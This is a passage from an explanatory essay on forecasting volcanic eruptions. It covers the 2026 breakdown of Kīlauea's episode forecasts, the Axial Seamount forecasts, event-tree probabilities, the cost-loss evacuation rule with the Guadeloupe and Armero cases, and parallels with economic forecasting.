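Episode 54 lowered the tilt by 12.7 microradians. By 7 September the ground had regained 13.2, and lava began to overflow from the north vent, so episode 55 seemed ready to begin. But there were no fountains. Lava overflowed 104 times in six days, and from 14 September new vents opened on and near the crater's northwest wall. By 16 September the ground had regained 15.7 microradians. In that day's notice, USGS said it was "not possible to forecast what might happen next".

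The calculation works only if the refilling rate is fairly steady and the target is close to the previous one, and neither condition still held. USGS explained in a notice of 12 October that irregular ground movements prevented the observatory from modelling the next episode. The chamber was already under more pressure than it usually reached before fountains. At the end of September, magma had also forced its way into a new underground crack. Anyone who kept using the old target would have expected fountains every day for almost six weeks.

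Episode 55 finally came on 17 October, when the observatory had no forecast window. Refilling then looked normal again, and three days later the observatory resumed forecasting, stating that it assumed the volcano had returned to its earlier pattern.

The observatory had foreseen that something like this might happen, but not when. In January, USGS (2026) reported that the pressure in the chamber before each episode had been slowly rising, and described three possible outcomes. The eruption could continue from the same vents, a new vent could form in or near the summit area, or magma could move into the volcano's East Rift Zone. USGS called the third the least likely but gave no probabilities. The second outcome occurred eight months later. The expected warning signs were faint, with only a small swarm of earthquakes in the area the night before and none immediately before the vents opened.

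In Big Island Now's *Volcano Watch* (2026), Johanson wrote that the increasingly unsteady refilling looked, in hindsight, like a possible sign of the change. It would have been difficult to use at the time because refilling had also been unsteady before episodes 53 and 54, and both followed the usual pattern. The reason for the interruptions is still unknown.

### Axial Seamount

Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 480 kilometres off the coast of Oregon, also swells as magma refills it. Bill Chadwick of Oregon State University and Scott Nooner of the University of North Carolina Wilmington use the rise of the seafloor to forecast its eruptions. In September 2014 they forecast that it would erupt in 2015, and it did in April of that year.

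In 2024, with the seafloor nearly back to its height before that eruption, they forecast another by the end of 2025. The swelling then slowed and 2025 passed without an eruption, so they moved the forecast to the middle or later part of 2026. Many of the revisions at Kīlauea came from the same kind of error, assuming that a refilling rate would last. But forecasters get a new test at Kīlauea every few weeks, while scientists have recorded only three eruptions at Axial, in 1998, 2011 and 2015, and one success and one failure are weak evidence of how reliable the method is.

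Lei, Sornette and colleagues are testing a different method at Axial, using the formula from Sornette's bubble model. They think a rock mass close to breaking, like a market close to a crash, may show accelerating change with faster and faster oscillations. They use live data from instruments cabled to the shore and make a forecast at least once a month. As in the Financial Bubble Experiment, they publish only a digital fingerprint of each forecast at first. They have promised to release the forecasts after the next eruption, or later if they turn out to be wrong.

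A volcano cannot react to a forecast as traders can, but Lei and colleagues still withhold their forecasts, to avoid premature interpretation and public controversy. Withholding them does little harm when the volcano is on an uninhabited seafloor, but it would be indefensible if there were a town below the volcano.

The monthly forecasts will provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests, because twelve forecasts of the same event are not independent of each other. The same is true of Sornette's bubble forecasts.

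### Multiplying along an event tree

Most dangerous volcanoes erupt too rarely for anyone to learn a pattern like Kīlauea's. They may show signs of unrest, such as earthquakes, gas emissions and swelling ground, and then go quiet without erupting. In 2002 Chris Newhall and Richard Hoblitt of the USGS set out a method for such cases. Forecasters divide the path from unrest to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the disaster. Volcanologists call the branching diagram of possible steps an event tree.

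Suppose a volcano above a town becomes restless, and the signs then get worse.

| Step | Mild unrest | Worse signs |
|---|---|---|
| Rising magma is causing the unrest | 60% | 95% |
| If so, the volcano erupts within a month | 25% | 60% |
| If it erupts, the eruption is large | 20% | 25% |
| If it is large, hot flows reach the town | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 1.5% | 7.1% |

During the mild unrest, the chance of an eruption caused by rising magma is 60% of 25%, or 15%. The chance of a large one is 20% of that, or 3%. Half of large eruptions would reach the town, so the town's risk is 1.5%. After the signs worsen, that risk is almost five times as high. As with recessions, a yes-or-no forecast would be "no" both times, so the mayor would not learn from it that the danger had grown.

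From 2004 Warner Marzocchi and his colleagues developed a Bayesian version, which combines general knowledge with a volcano's own record and allows for uncertainty in each probability. Suppose that at similar volcanoes about a quarter of such unrest leads to an eruption, and that volcanologists give this as much weight as eight observed cases, two of which ended in eruptions. This volcano has had four earlier periods of unrest, and three ended in eruptions. The combined estimate is (2 + 3)/(8 + 4), or 42%. With so few cases, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, which officials should also know.

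Small errors compound because the probabilities are multiplied together. If volcanologists overstate each of the four probabilities in the right-hand column by a fifth, the true risk to the town is 3.4% instead of 7.1%. Many of these probabilities come from expert judgement, and there are seldom enough eruptions to check them. The tree's main advantage may be that it shows where experts disagree. Two experts might agree about everything except whether magma is causing the unrest, and gas measurements could help to settle that.

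### When to evacuate

Volcanologists can estimate the risk, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose that evacuating the town costs $10 million and would avoid a loss of $200 million if the flows came. If p is the probability of that, evacuating is worthwhile on average when

p × 200 > 10, or p > 5%.

Under the cost–loss rule, officials should evacuate when the probability of an eruption is higher than the cost of evacuating divided by the loss that evacuating would avoid. During mild unrest, the expected loss is 1.5% of $200 million, or $3 million. This is less than the cost of evacuating, so they should keep watching. When the signs worsen, the expected loss rises to about $14 million, which is more than the cost, so they should evacuate.

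Most evacuations under this rule will be false alarms. At a probability of 7.1%, the flows reach the town in about one of every 14 evacuations. Those 14 evacuations cost $140 million and avoid a $200 million loss, so the policy is a good one despite the 13 false alarms.

The rule works only if its inputs are accurate. If half of the loss would happen anyway, for example because buildings cannot be moved, the threshold doubles to 10% and the same evacuation is no longer worthwhile. Officials must also put a value on lives, which many would rather avoid. But if they refuse to evacuate below a 20% risk, they are implicitly valuing the loss avoided at no more than $50 million.

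La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, was the subject of a famous false alarm in 1976. It began producing steam explosions, and some scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant that magma was rising. In August the authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people, emptying the island's capital, Basse-Terre, for months. No magma reached the surface and the eruption killed nobody. Haroun Tazieff, who had said there was no imminent danger, quarrelled publicly with Claude Allègre, who had supported the evacuation.

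A risk of 10% or 20% would probably have justified the evacuation, so the outcome alone does not show that evacuating was a mistake. However, the report of fresh glass turned out to be wrong. The scientists who relied on it had put too high a probability on the first step of the event tree, which raised their estimates of everything that followed.

The opposite error occurred in Colombia in 1985. In October scientists produced a map showing the town of Armero in the path of mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz. Officials hesitated to order an expensive evacuation that might prove unnecessary. On 13 November a fairly small eruption melted part of the summit's ice, and the mudflows reached Armero more than two hours later. They killed over 20,000 people, most of whom could have walked to higher ground in that time.

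### Markets and volcanoes

Kīlauea's pattern held through about 50 published forecasts, from January 2025 to August 2026. The observatory can publish its method and every forecast without weakening the pattern. A comparable pattern in share prices would probably have faded much sooner, because traders would have acted on it.

The volcano's pattern broke in September 2026 even though the volcano could not react to the forecast. So when a market pattern disappears after publication, forecasters cannot assume that traders eliminated it. The pattern may have been a coincidence, or the conditions behind it may have changed. This example suggests that McLean and Pontiff were right to try to separate these explanations when they studied stock market patterns.

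The forecasting failure at Kīlauea most resembles the structural breaks that Hendry and Clements studied in economics. The observatory's equation described the volcano well until the target shifted, and forecasts based on the old target were then wrong day after day. Because the observatory measures tilt continuously, it could tell within days that its model had stopped working. Macroeconomists usually have much less data for detecting such breaks.

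Volcanoes are also hard to forecast for reasons of their own. Nobody can inspect a magma chamber, while economists can ask people about their plans, even if those plans add up imperfectly. The comparison therefore shows only that removing people's reactions would not be enough to make economic forecasts accurate, not how accurate those forecasts would be.

Forecasts do influence how an eruption affects people. Before Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, volcanologists persuaded the authorities to evacuate tens of thousands of people. The USGS and its Philippine counterpart estimated that this saved at least 5,000 lives. Even at Kīlauea, where the lava has stayed inside a closed area, a forecast can affect how many visitors compete for the roughly 70 parking spaces at one of the main viewpoints.

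A published forecast of deaths would therefore change the number of deaths, which is the problem Grunberg and Modigliani studied. Suppose an eruption would kill 10,000 people without a warning, and four of them leave for each death forecast. If volcanologists forecast F deaths, 10,000 − 4F people will die, so the only forecast that comes true is 2,000. Volcanologists would not choose that forecast for its accuracy, because a higher one would save more lives. A warning that the flows will probably kill anyone who stays in the valley is conditional, so it remains correct even if everybody leaves.
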